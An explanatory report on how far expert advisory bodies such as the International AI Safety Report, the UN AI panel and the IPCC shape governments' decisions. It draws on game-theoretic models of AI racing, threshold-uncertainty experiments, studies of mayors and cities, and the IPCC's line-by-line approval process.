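# How effective expert advisory bodies are in international AI governance

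## What expert advisory bodies are and how their influence can be judged

International AI governance is the effort by countries to coordinate their conduct on artificial intelligence through treaties, shared standards, joint institutions or parallel national rules. Since 2018, governments have called on a series of expert groups to help. The best known today are the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). Governments commissioned the Safety Report after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The UN General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 experts in February 2026. Most such groups deliver a report, but it is much less clear whether the reports change what countries do. Most of the evidence comes from fields such as climate, the ozone layer and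 food safety, where experts have advised governments for decades.

An expert advisory body is a group of specialists whom governments or international organisations formally ask to inform their decisions, but who cannot make those decisions themselves. Even eminent researchers who publish an open letter on their own initiative do not meet this definition. Expert advisory bodies usually produce assessments, which are structured reviews of existing research for decision makers. They have also delivered short briefs, numeric limits, computer models, draft texts, test results and working monitoring systems, so "output" is a better general word.

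Expert advice can be far removed from any decision. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the Expert Advisory Panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). According to the report, the panel gave the chair "technical feedback only" and does not endorse any particular policy.

### Regulators, forums and lobbies

A regulator can impose requirements and penalise those who refuse to comply. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates regulation from advice in its outline of possible international bodies for AI. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks, while a different organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance.

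A negotiating forum, such as the G7 or a conference of the parties to a treaty, consists of government delegates looking for a compromise between their interests. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new bodies, distinguishes scientific bodies, which try to get states to see a problem the same way, from political bodies, which try to get them to agree on a response.

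Lobbies are harder to distinguish from expert groups, because lobbies employ experts and experts have opinions. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), an essay on how specialists shape what states want, suggests looking at how each group reacts when evidence undermines its beliefs about cause and effect. Experts would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. The essay's example is whaling, where the scientists who study whales differed in this respect from both the whaling industry's managers and the environmental lobby. The test is sensible, but it can be applied only after such evidence has appeared.

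### How advice reaches a decision

Haas disputed the view that states know their interests and bargain over them, because on technical questions they often don't know what their interests are. For example, a government that hears the ozone layer is being damaged has no settled interest in the matter until somebody explains what causes the damage and who will suffer from it.

Haas used the term epistemic community for a network of professionals who supply such explanations and share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project to which they apply their skills. An expert advisory body is not necessarily an epistemic community. Governments often want members from a range of regions and disciplines, and a body chosen this way may contain two rival communities, or none. When experts split into factions, Haas noted, politics tends to settle the issue.

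Expert advice can influence a decision in at least five ways, and the earliest is by shaping the agenda. Decision makers often look for help only after a shock, which can be a scientific finding that reaches the news. Experts can then explain which options will not work, leaving ministers fewer to choose from.

Experts can also give all sides the same facts, and not only through reports. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes an example from south-west Nebraska, which draws its water from an over-pumped aquifer. Farmers and state managers asked modellers how a cap on pumping, or a switch from corn to wheat, would affect depletion. Federal and university scientists worked those questions into a model that the parties could use to test rules before adopting them.

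Advisory bodies can also have influence through a third route, by supplying wording. Delegates who have to agree on a text under a deadline will take a usable definition, risk category or number from wherever they find it. This route leaves the clearest trace, since anyone can compare the two documents. That visibility also makes it easy to overrate, because the borrowed words may end up in a non-binding declaration.

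Haas emphasized the people in an epistemic community, who take posts in ministries and international secretariats, bring their understanding of the problem with them, and keep in touch through conferences and joint research. Officials whom they persuade in one country then influence officials in others, and the effect can outlast any single document.

Finally, expert advice can help domestic actors argue for a policy. Cash and colleagues report that by the late 1990s, several groundwater districts in Texas were ready to restrict pumping but had no credible study to convince their constituents. Leaders also use experts less admirably, to justify a policy they have already chosen, to share the blame if it fails, or to defend a decision to wait.

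Scholars disagree about how much influence experts have. Haas conceded that studies of American science policy had found that scientists had, at best, slight and passing influence. The case studies that the essay introduces point to greater influence, in fields from nuclear arms control to food aid. But one of them, on the British and American economic settlement after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict. Twenty years later, Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most of the research still looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Relying on single cases is a weakness because it makes influence hard to tell from coincidence, and because it is tempting for researchers to pick cases in which something happened.

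### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Much expert work is never read by the people it was meant for. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) traces the success or failure of such work to three qualities. Salience is how far the work answers a question decision makers currently face. Credibility is how far its users believe it is scientifically sound. Legitimacy is how far they believe the process was fair and considered their interests. Other researchers have adopted this scheme. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, for example, uses it but calls salience "relevance" and credibility "quality".

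All three are judgements by users, so one government may find a document credible while another doubts it. Users who cannot check the science rely on proxies, such as who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. An output also needs enough of each quality, because it can fail if it falls short on one. The standard example is the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s. The parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions the assessment's scientists had asked, and they largely ignored it.

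Raising one quality can lower another, as happened in Canada's Atlantic fisheries. In the late 1980s, the scientists who advised on fish stocks there sat on a committee inside the fisheries ministry. Such closeness generally makes advice more salient, because it answers the questions managers have, and it tends to make managers trust the advice. But inshore fishermen thought that both the ministry and the committee were politicised. They also objected that the stock calculations used catch figures from the offshore fleet and could not account for the falling catches that inshore boats were seeing. Then the northern cod stocks collapsed. The fishermen left out of the process had held some of the missing data, so their complaint concerned the quality of the science as well as fairness. The ministry later opened up its procedure, and preliminary interviews suggested that legitimacy and credibility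 both improved.

Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN Panel faces a dilemma, because heavy government involvement can compromise an expert body's credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant.

The framework is more useful for description than for prediction. Cash and colleagues built it from a literature review, workshops and comparative cases in water, climate forecasting, crop breeding and fisheries. They admit they have no formula for the balance, and they do not say where the thresholds lie. Using the framework also risks circular reasoning, because anyone can call a report insufficiently salient after it has been ignored. Salience can explain the outcome only if there is separate evidence for it, such as what was on delegates' agenda when the report arrived.

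### A two-country example

Suppose an output does well on all three counts and both governments believe it. A simple game shows when this would change what they do. Each of two countries chooses between restraint and racing ahead in a dangerous line of AI development. The numbers are one country's payoffs, and the other country faces the same table.

| This country's choice | Other restrains | Other races |
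|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, before the report | 5 | 2 |
| Race, after the report | 3 | 2 |

Before the report, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other shows restraint, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer mutual restraint, which would give them 4 each.

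Now an expert report convinces both governments that racing alone is worth only 3, say because the winner might well lose control of what it had built. Restraint has become the better reply to restraint (4 against 3). Racing is still the better reply to racing (2 against 0). Everything now turns on what each country expects of the other. If *p* is the probability it puts on the other restraining, its expected payoffs are:

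- restrain: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- race: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ 2/3. The options are equally good at exactly two-thirds, and restraint is better above it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call such a figure a minimum trust threshold, a term they take from the political scientist Andrew Kydd.

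The threshold moves unevenly. A report that cut the value of racing alone from 5 to 4.5 would change no behaviour at all, since racing would still win in both columns. At a value of 4, restraint would make sense only for a country certain of its rival. At 2, even odds would do. So experts could shift opinion for years with nothing to show for it and then see a small further shift matter a great deal. (Experimenters have tested a related idea with real players, by varying how precisely a group knows the threshold at which disaster strikes.)

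Researchers disagree about which of these games AI resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then rejects it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be so dangerous that states face the second kind of game, a trust dilemma. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 each for cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0, the calculation above gives a threshold of one in nine. States therefore need very little trust to cooperate under these payoffs, but the payoffs themselves are disputed.

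*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the harm from losing control of AI as a variable and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states competing for a winner-takes-all prize with little technological uncertainty, its formulas make a mutual pause stable once a state considers a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state would pause even while its rival races once that ratio reaches about 8.9. Between these two values, the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. The ratio reflects how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be, which an expert body could influence.

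A new report confirming the danger will not change the course of a government that already accepts the danger but values the prize more. Even if a report does change the payoffs, a government still cannot be sure that the other country will hold back. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) argued that states build trust through costly signals, which are steps that a trustworthy state is more willing to risk than an untrustworthy one. Endorsing an assessment carries very little risk, so it does little to build trust. Verification does more because it makes cheating visible, although inspectors may also learn secrets that a state wants to keep. Experts can contribute to verification too, but through a monitoring system rather than a report.

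A joint report has one advantage over two secret national ones, because both governments can accept it publicly, which gives each some evidence, though weak, that the other believes it. A country that still thinks racing alone is worth 5 will race, so restraint makes sense for a government only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other believes the report.

Information can also make matters worse. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that publishes a verified warning about a dangerous capability. Defenders use the warning to patch their systems. A rival learns that haste is risky, but also that the sender is probably ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. If the second effect is strong enough, the rival sometimes speeds up even though it fully believes the warning. The model covers laboratories disclosing their own findings, and a body that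 reviews published research reveals less about who is ahead. When a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings still reduce that risk on balance, so the model does not justify silence.

### Levels of influence and six questions

People call a report influential both when a minister mentions it and when it leads a factory to stop emitting a pollutant. A four-level scale distinguishes these kinds of influence.

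| Level | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|
| Cited | Officials or official documents refer to the output |
| Used in wording or agendas | Its terms, categories or questions turn up in an official text or a meeting's programme |
| Changed a decision | A government or organisation chose something it would not otherwise have chosen |
| Changed conduct | Ministries, companies or laboratories then behaved differently |

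Experts can be part of the decision-making process and still not reach the top level of the scale. Coastal states took control of fishing out to 200 miles around 1980, with high hopes for a new generation of fisheries scientists and their models. Two decades later, there was little sign that overfishing had significantly diminished in most of those waters. The scale also doesn't measure whether the advice was good, since a body can be influential and wrong. Haas explicitly studied the influence of experts and left aside whether they were correct.

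Six questions make it possible to compare a fisheries committee with a UN panel:

1. Who asked for the advice? A government that requested an answer has at least some reason to read it.
2. What did the body deliver? A number or a model enters a decision differently from a 300-page review.
3. Who approved the output? Sometimes the authors alone do. Under line-by-line approval, government delegates agree each sentence of the summary with them. Many bodies also follow the rule that their work be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive: they may describe evidence and options but may not recommend a policy.
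4. Which decision did it feed? Some bodies report to a negotiation with a date, others to the world in general.
5. What changed, on the scale above?
6. Would that have happened anyway?

The last question is what would have happened without the expert body, and it is the one that advocates of expert bodies most often skip. Roussel and colleagues say that expert warnings about AI in 2023 triggered rapid political action, citing an American executive order, the Bletchley summit and the first national safety institutes, which all followed within months. This sequence is consistent with their claim, but it is equally consistent with the sudden spread of chatbots having alarmed scientists and politicians at the same time.

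Haas and the other contributors to the 1992 collection dealt with this by comparing policymakers in one country before and after experts became active, and by comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. The second comparison is impossible or nearly so for a global report that every government receives on the same day. Researchers are left with the slower work of studying drafts, minutes and the recollections of negotiators, who have their own reasons for crediting the experts or leaving them out.

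## Experiments and comparative studies on whether expert advice changes decisions

Because a global report reaches every government at once, researchers have run their experiments on a smaller scale. They have varied what groups of students know about a shared danger, invited some mayors but not others to hear about research, and checked whether cities adopted policies that those cities had tested. Other scholars have compared whole institutions, which is closer to international governance but lacks a control group.

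### A game about a shared danger

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for efforts to avert a disaster. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a certain threshold, every member lost €15. (A separate €20, which players could not spend on chips, made sure that nobody ended up owing money.)

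Before buying chips, each player proposed a group target and pledged to buy a certain number. These announcements were visible to everyone but not binding. With a threshold of 150 chips, each of the ten players' fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. Each player goes home with €32.50 if everyone buys their fair share, or €16 if nobody buys anything.

When the players knew that the threshold was 150, eight out of ten groups reached it. All ten groups reached it when the players knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Groups bought 77 chips on average, and only one in ten reduced the probability of disaster at all, to 93 per cent.

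The students in these groups took the danger seriously. They proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, 166 chips on average against 152, and their pledges added up to about 158. But 82 per cent of these students then bought less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of those who knew the threshold bought at least as much as they had pledged.

The reason lies in what a single chip can achieve. Suppose that nine players have bought their share of the number that would make the group completely safe, and the tenth is thinking of skipping one of the €1 chips. Skipping it saves €1 and forfeits the 5-cent return, a net gain of 95 cents. It also raises the probability of losing €15. If the possible thresholds span a range of *R* chips, all equally likely, one missing chip raises that probability by 1/*R*. The chip is therefore worth buying only if

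15/*R* ≥ 0.95, which means *R* ≤ 15.8.

Players who expect the others to do their share will want to do theirs if the range is narrower than this. When it is wider, each player does better by holding back, which puts the group in a prisoner's dilemma.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this dividing line with 500 students, using five ranges centred on 150.

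| Possible thresholds | Value of the last chip in avoided losses | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 condition each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. No group in the 140 to 160 condition escaped it, although the range was only ten chips wider. The break comes where the theory predicts, but ten groups per condition is a small sample. The results in the first and last rows are also identical to those of 2012, so the two papers probably share those groups and are not fully independent.

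### When science narrows the uncertainty only partway

Narrowing the range of uncertainty from 100 chips to 30, a 70 per cent reduction, saved no group from disaster. Narrowing it from 20 to 10 made a large difference. An expert body could therefore steadily improve its estimates for many years without visibly affecting cooperation. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks that uncertainty about climate thresholds would have to fall almost to zero, but that this can never happen.

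The players in these games faced the same uncertainty throughout, whereas real findings arrive after countries have settled into habits. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people in Western Australia play a ten-round version in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay in up to $4 a round. A group that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of the money its members had kept. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received an unexpected warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

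A warning that narrowed the total contribution needed to avoid disaster to between $84 and $156 had no measurable effect. The average chance of avoiding disaster was 38 per cent, against 42 per cent without any warning. A warning that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, and the chance of avoiding disaster was 61 per cent. With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 61 and 42 per cent could be due to chance.

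The groups that received the sharper warning aimed for the middle of the range, about $120, which left them with roughly even odds of being safe. Another $2 from each player would have made them completely safe, but only two groups in ten reached that level. If governments behave the same way, they are likely to aim for the centre when an expert body publishes a central estimate with a range around it. The body may do better to lead with the safe end of the range.

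This evidence is discouraging for AI red lines, because experts cannot say to within 5 per cent at what level of capability an AI system becomes impossible to control, and they have not even agreed on the units. But the formula suggests that experts could still help by informing governments about the size of the loss. The dividing line is the loss divided by the net saving from holding back, so if players believed that the loss was €30 instead of €15, the line would move from 15.8 to 31.6. The range from 135 to 165, which is 30 wide, would then fall on the cooperative side. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this larger loss, but they found that making the loss uncertain while keeping the same average made no difference. In theory, then, cooperation depends on how bad governments expect a catastrophe to be on average, not on how precisely they know it.

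Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should rely less on fear of the threshold and design treaties that change countries' incentives. Their examples include the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty and the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships, which limited oil releases through technical standards for tankers. Such standards work when each country gains more from adopting them as others do the same. Specialists could help write such a standard without knowing where the threshold lies.

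### Mayors, cities and legislators

The students in these games believed what the experimenters told them about the danger, but officials may not read the research, may not believe it, or may believe it and not act on it. Brazil's mayors are useful for studying this because voters elect them directly and they have considerable personal power over local policy.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments that together covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, they randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials showing that such letters work, and the mayors who attended left with a short printed brief. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later.

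In the control group, 32 per cent of municipalities used reminders. Attending the session raised the probability of using them by about 10 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the researchers used the random invitation to separate the effect of the session from differences between mayors who attended and those who did not. Averaged over all invited mayors, the increase was roughly 4 points.

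This counts as changed conduct on the four-level scale of influence, which makes it unusually strong evidence that telling political leaders about research can matter. Hjort and colleagues are cautious about how far the result generalises, because the letters were cheap and politically harmless, and an organisation that the mayors trusted hosted the session. They also cannot rule out that a plain recommendation, with no evidence attached, would have worked as well. This matters for expert bodies that are allowed to describe evidence but not to recommend a policy, because the mayors may have responded to the recommendation rather than the evidence.

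The other experiment, with 764 local officials, looked at beliefs about early childhood programmes. Participants gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the result of a study, and they moved their beliefs towards it. They gave more weight to larger studies, though probably less than they should have. About a quarter did not change their minds.

Officials can also misread the evidence they are given. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, about a fifth of them policymakers and the rest aid practitioners and researchers. Participants estimated a programme's effect, saw invented study results that varied at random, and then estimated the effect again. They changed their estimates more when the results were better than they expected than when they were worse,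 and they paid too little attention to confidence intervals. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than a correct calculation would give, with a margin of uncertainty 31 per cent too narrow. Policymakers also started out more confident in their views than researchers did, despite knowing less about the programmes.

The bias towards good news is less certain, because Hjort and colleagues looked for it in Brazil and found little sign of it. Both studies suggest that officials underuse information about precision. Vivalt and Coville found that presenting this information differently partly helped, as participants responded more sensibly to sample sizes than to the equivalent confidence intervals. The results shown to participants were hypothetical, and the study did not track their later decisions.

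Even officials who understand the evidence may not act on it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that tests small changes to government communications. Although conditions were unusually favourable, because the cities had helped to design each new letter or email and had cleared the legal and political obstacles beforehand, they adopted the tested version in only 27 per cent of cases.

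The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a version. They adopted 30 per cent of the versions with a statistically significant benefit and 25 per cent of those that had appeared to do harm. Adoption depended mainly on whether the city had already been sending a similar letter before the trial. Cities that had been sending one adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases. When the trial had required a new letter, cities adopted it in only 6 of 52 cases, and in most of the other cases they stopped sending any letter. The gap between the two adoption rates was 55 percentage points, while the academics and specialists whom the researchers had asked to forecast the results expected 11.

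Forgetting does not seem to explain the gap between trials that used old letters and those that used new ones, because 14 of the 15 city contacts who said they remembered their trial's result remembered it correctly. City employees who were asked what would help ranked priority from decision makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia. They did not randomly assign trials to old and new letters, so some unmeasured difference could still be responsible, although the gap also appears when they compare trials within the same city.

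For an international body, the nearest equivalent of an existing letter is a procedure that will run anyway, such as the scheduled revision of a technical standard. Somebody can adopt a finding that fits into that procedure by changing the wording. If the finding requires a new institution, somebody has to build it first, and most of the American cities gave up when they had to build something new.

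Another approach is to supply people instead of documents. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration pairs researchers with offices in the US Congress that work on children and families. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, a review of the programme, describes a pilot in which ten offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers and analysis. A later randomised trial by Crowley and colleagues (2021) found that participating offices made more use of research in the bills they introduced. This shows influence on the wording of bills, not on whether they pass, and most bills die in committee.

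### Why citation counts are weak evidence

Citations are an attractive way to evaluate expert bodies because they are easy to count, and at first sight they seem to be associated with success. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) reports on a review of 30 years of federal bills on behavioural health. Bills that explicitly referred to scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as bills that did not.

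This is only a correlation, and an obvious alternative explanation is that a bill's chances of passing may affect how many citations it gets. A sponsor who expects a bill to pass has good reason to assign experienced staff, who add references, while a bill introduced to make a point needs none. If that explains the correlation, adding citations to a bill with no chance of passing would not help it pass.

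Politicians also choose what to cite. An analysis of American policy documents from 1995 to 2021, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, found that Democratic and Republican congressional committees, and the think tanks on each side, cited largely different studies. Both parties cited more science over the period, but each may have been collecting support for what it already believed. A rise in citations across rival countries could hide the same division.

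A citation shows only that somebody knew of a document, and counting citations also misses influence that leaves no reference. A Brazilian reminder letter mentions a deadline and perhaps a fine, and nobody would expect it to cite a trial, so a citation count would have missed the session that led to the letter. A count would also miss an adviser talking a minister out of a bad idea.

### Comparing whole institutions

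None of these experiments involved a standing international body. The evidence on such bodies comes from comparisons between cases, the most substantial of which are from environmental policy. *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Mitchell, Clark, Cash and Dickson, belongs to the same line of research as the scheme of salience, credibility and legitimacy. It treats an assessment as a social process between experts and users, with the published report as only one part. In *Science and Politics in International Environmental Regimes*, Andresen and colleagues (2000) compared five areas of cooperation, including whaling, the ozone layer and climate. They asked how a scientific body can stay independent of governments while being involved enough to be useful to them. According to both books, the relationship between scientists and officials matters as well as the quality of the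 science, and neither book offers a design that works regardless of the politics.

Comparative work in AI governance has mostly been a search for models to copy. *International AI Institutions* lists 35 existing institutions that proposals commonly cite and another 24 that deserve more attention. It leaves the effectiveness of each model to future research. The UN's High-level Advisory Body, which advised the Secretary-General on AI in 2023 and 2024, also pointed to existing institutions in its interim report without evaluating how well they worked.

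Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) tried to fill part of that gap in *AI Global Governance*, written for two civil society organisations, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Non-profit Law. They examined seventeen mechanisms, one of which was still only a UN proposal. The clearest example of an expert advisory body among them is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Others, such as the physics laboratory CERN, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the interbank messaging network SWIFT, do very different work.

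Canales and colleagues assessed these bodies by their effect on human rights, so the study can't rank them by their influence on decisions. It is more useful on process. They note that the IPCC has too few experts from poorer countries, and that its reports are perceived as owing more to political consensus than to evidence. They recommend that any AI counterpart work in shorter cycles than the IPCC's, which last about five years, and study social effects as well as the technical science. They relied mainly on public documents and a few interviews, and describe their findings as preliminary.

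The choice of cases is a more serious problem for this literature than the choice of yardstick. Canales and colleagues chose mechanisms that the UN interim report or earlier academic work had already mentioned. This is a sensible way to join a debate, but a poor way to learn what causes success, because well-known institutions are mostly those that survived. Any feature that the IPCC, CERN and Gavi share may be equally common among bodies that closed after three years. To find out, researchers would need a list of all the expert bodies that governments set up in some period, including the ones that failed.

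### From students and mayors to rival states

Some differences between the Magdeburg game and a contest between states should make disaster easier to avoid, and others should make it harder. States deal with each other repeatedly, which should help. In the ten-round game, groups facing the widest uncertainty still had a 42 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, while in the single-round games the chance was close to zero. Part of that gap probably arose because the range in the ten-round game started at zero, so every dollar contributed reduced the risk a little, whereas the first 100 chips in Magdeburg did not reduce it at all.

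Rivalry, by contrast, would make restraint harder. The students gained nothing from one another's losses, but a state may want a lead in AI because its rivals would be behind. If every expensive chip a player withheld also earned that player €1 at the others' expense, the net saving from holding back would rise from 95 cents to €1.95, and the dividing line would fall from 15.8 to 7.7. Even the range from 145 to 155, in which four groups had made themselves safe, would then be too wide, at 10. The students also had no reason to doubt the announced range, while a government may suspect that a rival's scientists helped to write the estimate. Science would therefore probably have to be more precise and more credible than the experiments suggest before it could hold back competing states on its own.

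The Brazilian result applies to decisions that benefit a government whatever others do. A mayor who sends reminder letters collects more tax regardless of what neighbouring towns do, and doesn't have to trust them. Some AI policies are similar. A government that tests AI systems before using them in its hospitals benefits even if no other country does the same, and if many governments act on the same advice, they coordinate through parallel national rules. An agreement to delay a dangerous line of research is different, because each side's restraint is worth little without the other's. The evidence from Brazil gives almost no reason to expect a report to produce such an agreement.

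An international report on AI lacks nearly all the advantages that the American cities had. Its readers did not design the research, the findings do not come from their own country, and the policies at issue cost far more than a redesigned letter. So 27 per cent looks like a generous guess at how often governments would follow such a report. The main counterargument is that a warning about catastrophic risk might get priority from heads of government, at least while they are worried. City employees said they lacked priority from the top, and a letter about late bills was never likely to get much of it.

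## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

People who propose an international expert body for AI usually have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. Hundreds of unpaid scientists review published research for its reports, and the IPCC does no research of its own. Its 195 member governments commission each report, agree on its outline and approve its summary.

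### How the IPCC produces a report

Government delegates meet about twice a year in a plenary, which decides by consensus. At the start of each assessment cycle, they elect a bureau of experts to lead the work. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways of cutting emissions (mitigation). A synthesis report then combines their findings.

Work on a report starts with scoping, in which experts propose an outline and the plenary approves it. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau nominate authors. Each working group's bureau members choose among the nominees, considering expertise, region, gender and earlier IPCC experience. Two scientists lead each chapter, one of them from a developing country.

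Rich countries still have an advantage, as Hannah Hughes found in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a study of what a planned panel on drug-resistant infections could learn from the IPCC. More than 90 per cent of contact offices in developed countries nominated authors for the 2007 assessment, but only half of those in developing countries did.

Drafts go through three rounds of review, first by experts, then by experts and governments, and finally by governments alone, according to *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), Earth Negotiations Bulletin's record of a closed plenary meeting. The 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming drew about 42,000 comments, and its authors had to respond to all of them. After the last round, delegates approve the summary line by line. An assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke, and the IPCC has completed six.

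The IPCC's rulebook requires reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", as Keating (2026) notes in *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Authors can therefore calculate how fast emissions would have to fall to keep warming below a given limit, but can't tell governments to adopt that limit.

Authors also share a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, "likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "extremely likely" at least 95. The IPCC introduced this vocabulary gradually, and it helps readers follow one finding through all six assessments.

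| Year | What the IPCC concluded about the human role in warming | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Warming so far could be largely natural | None |
| 1995 | The evidence on balance suggests a human influence | None |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most recent warming | At least 66% |
| 2007 | They very likely did | At least 90% |
| 2013 | Humans are extremely likely to be the main cause | At least 95% |
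| 2021 | Human influence is beyond doubt | Stated as fact |

In a 2014 study across 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that people read the IPCC's likelihood terms, such as "very likely", as probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical ranges next to the terms reduced the misreading.

Governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992, when the IPCC still could not rule out a natural cause of warming. The IPCC has since become more certain that humans are responsible, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than 60 per cent since 1990. Emissions might have grown faster without the IPCC, so this is weak evidence of failure. But it fits the threshold experiments, in which better estimates often did not increase cooperation.

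### Line-by-line approval in practice

Approving a summary takes about a week. A chair puts a sentence on the screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors, who are in the room, say whether the new wording still matches the underlying chapter. Once nobody objects, the chair brings down the gavel and the meeting moves on to the next sentence. If a few delegations cannot agree, they work on the passage separately with some of the authors.

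The main risk in this procedure is that true statements may be left out. The authors' veto makes it hard for delegates to insert false statements, but removing true ones is much easier because one determined government can hold up a sentence until the others give in.

The main benefit of government review and approval of IPCC reports comes from the work officials do beforehand. To comment on a draft, a ministry has to read it, consult other departments and form a view. Hughes describes this as a way of spreading knowledge inside governments, and one participant in her discussions said it creates "ownership" of the result. But fewer governments take part than the membership suggests. About 120 of the 195 members attend a typical plenary, and around 40 actively participate in decisions and approvals. Meetings also overrun, and delegates from poorer countries whose travel the IPCC pays for have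 had to leave before the end.

Environmental and business groups attending as observers could also speak during the line-by-line approval sessions until 1995. That year, participants noticed an American industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to slow the meeting down. The IPCC then restricted the role of observers.

The best-documented case of political editing is from Berlin in April 2014, where delegates were approving the summary of the mitigation report. Charts in the draft grouped countries by income and showed that upper-middle-income countries, above all China, accounted for most of the recent growth in emissions. In the UN climate talks, a list drawn up in 1992 determined which countries had to cut emissions, and several developing countries saw the new grouping as a way to reopen that list. Delegates removed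 the charts from the summary, but the charts stayed in the full report. Robert Stavins, a lead author of the chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that delegates had also cut almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject.

Scientists who had worked on the report then argued about it in the journal *Science*. David Victor and colleagues thought that governments had removed some of the material policymakers most needed, and wanted researchers to develop better ways of categorising countries. Navroz Dubash and colleagues replied that the presentation of data has political implications, so the delegates were not simply suppressing facts. Their point is strong in this case, because a chart by current income draws attention to China's recent growth, while a chart of emissions since 1850 would draw it to Europe and North America. But the summary could have shown both.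 Leaving both out made it less useful to negotiators, who were about to face the question of how to share out the effort under the agreement due in Paris the following year.

### The 1990 report and the 1992 convention

The UN General Assembly endorsed the IPCC in December 1988 and asked it for a review of the science and for elements of a possible climate convention. The IPCC published its first report in 1990. That December the Assembly set up a negotiating committee, which took over the search for policy responses and left the IPCC to provide scientific and technical advice. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992.

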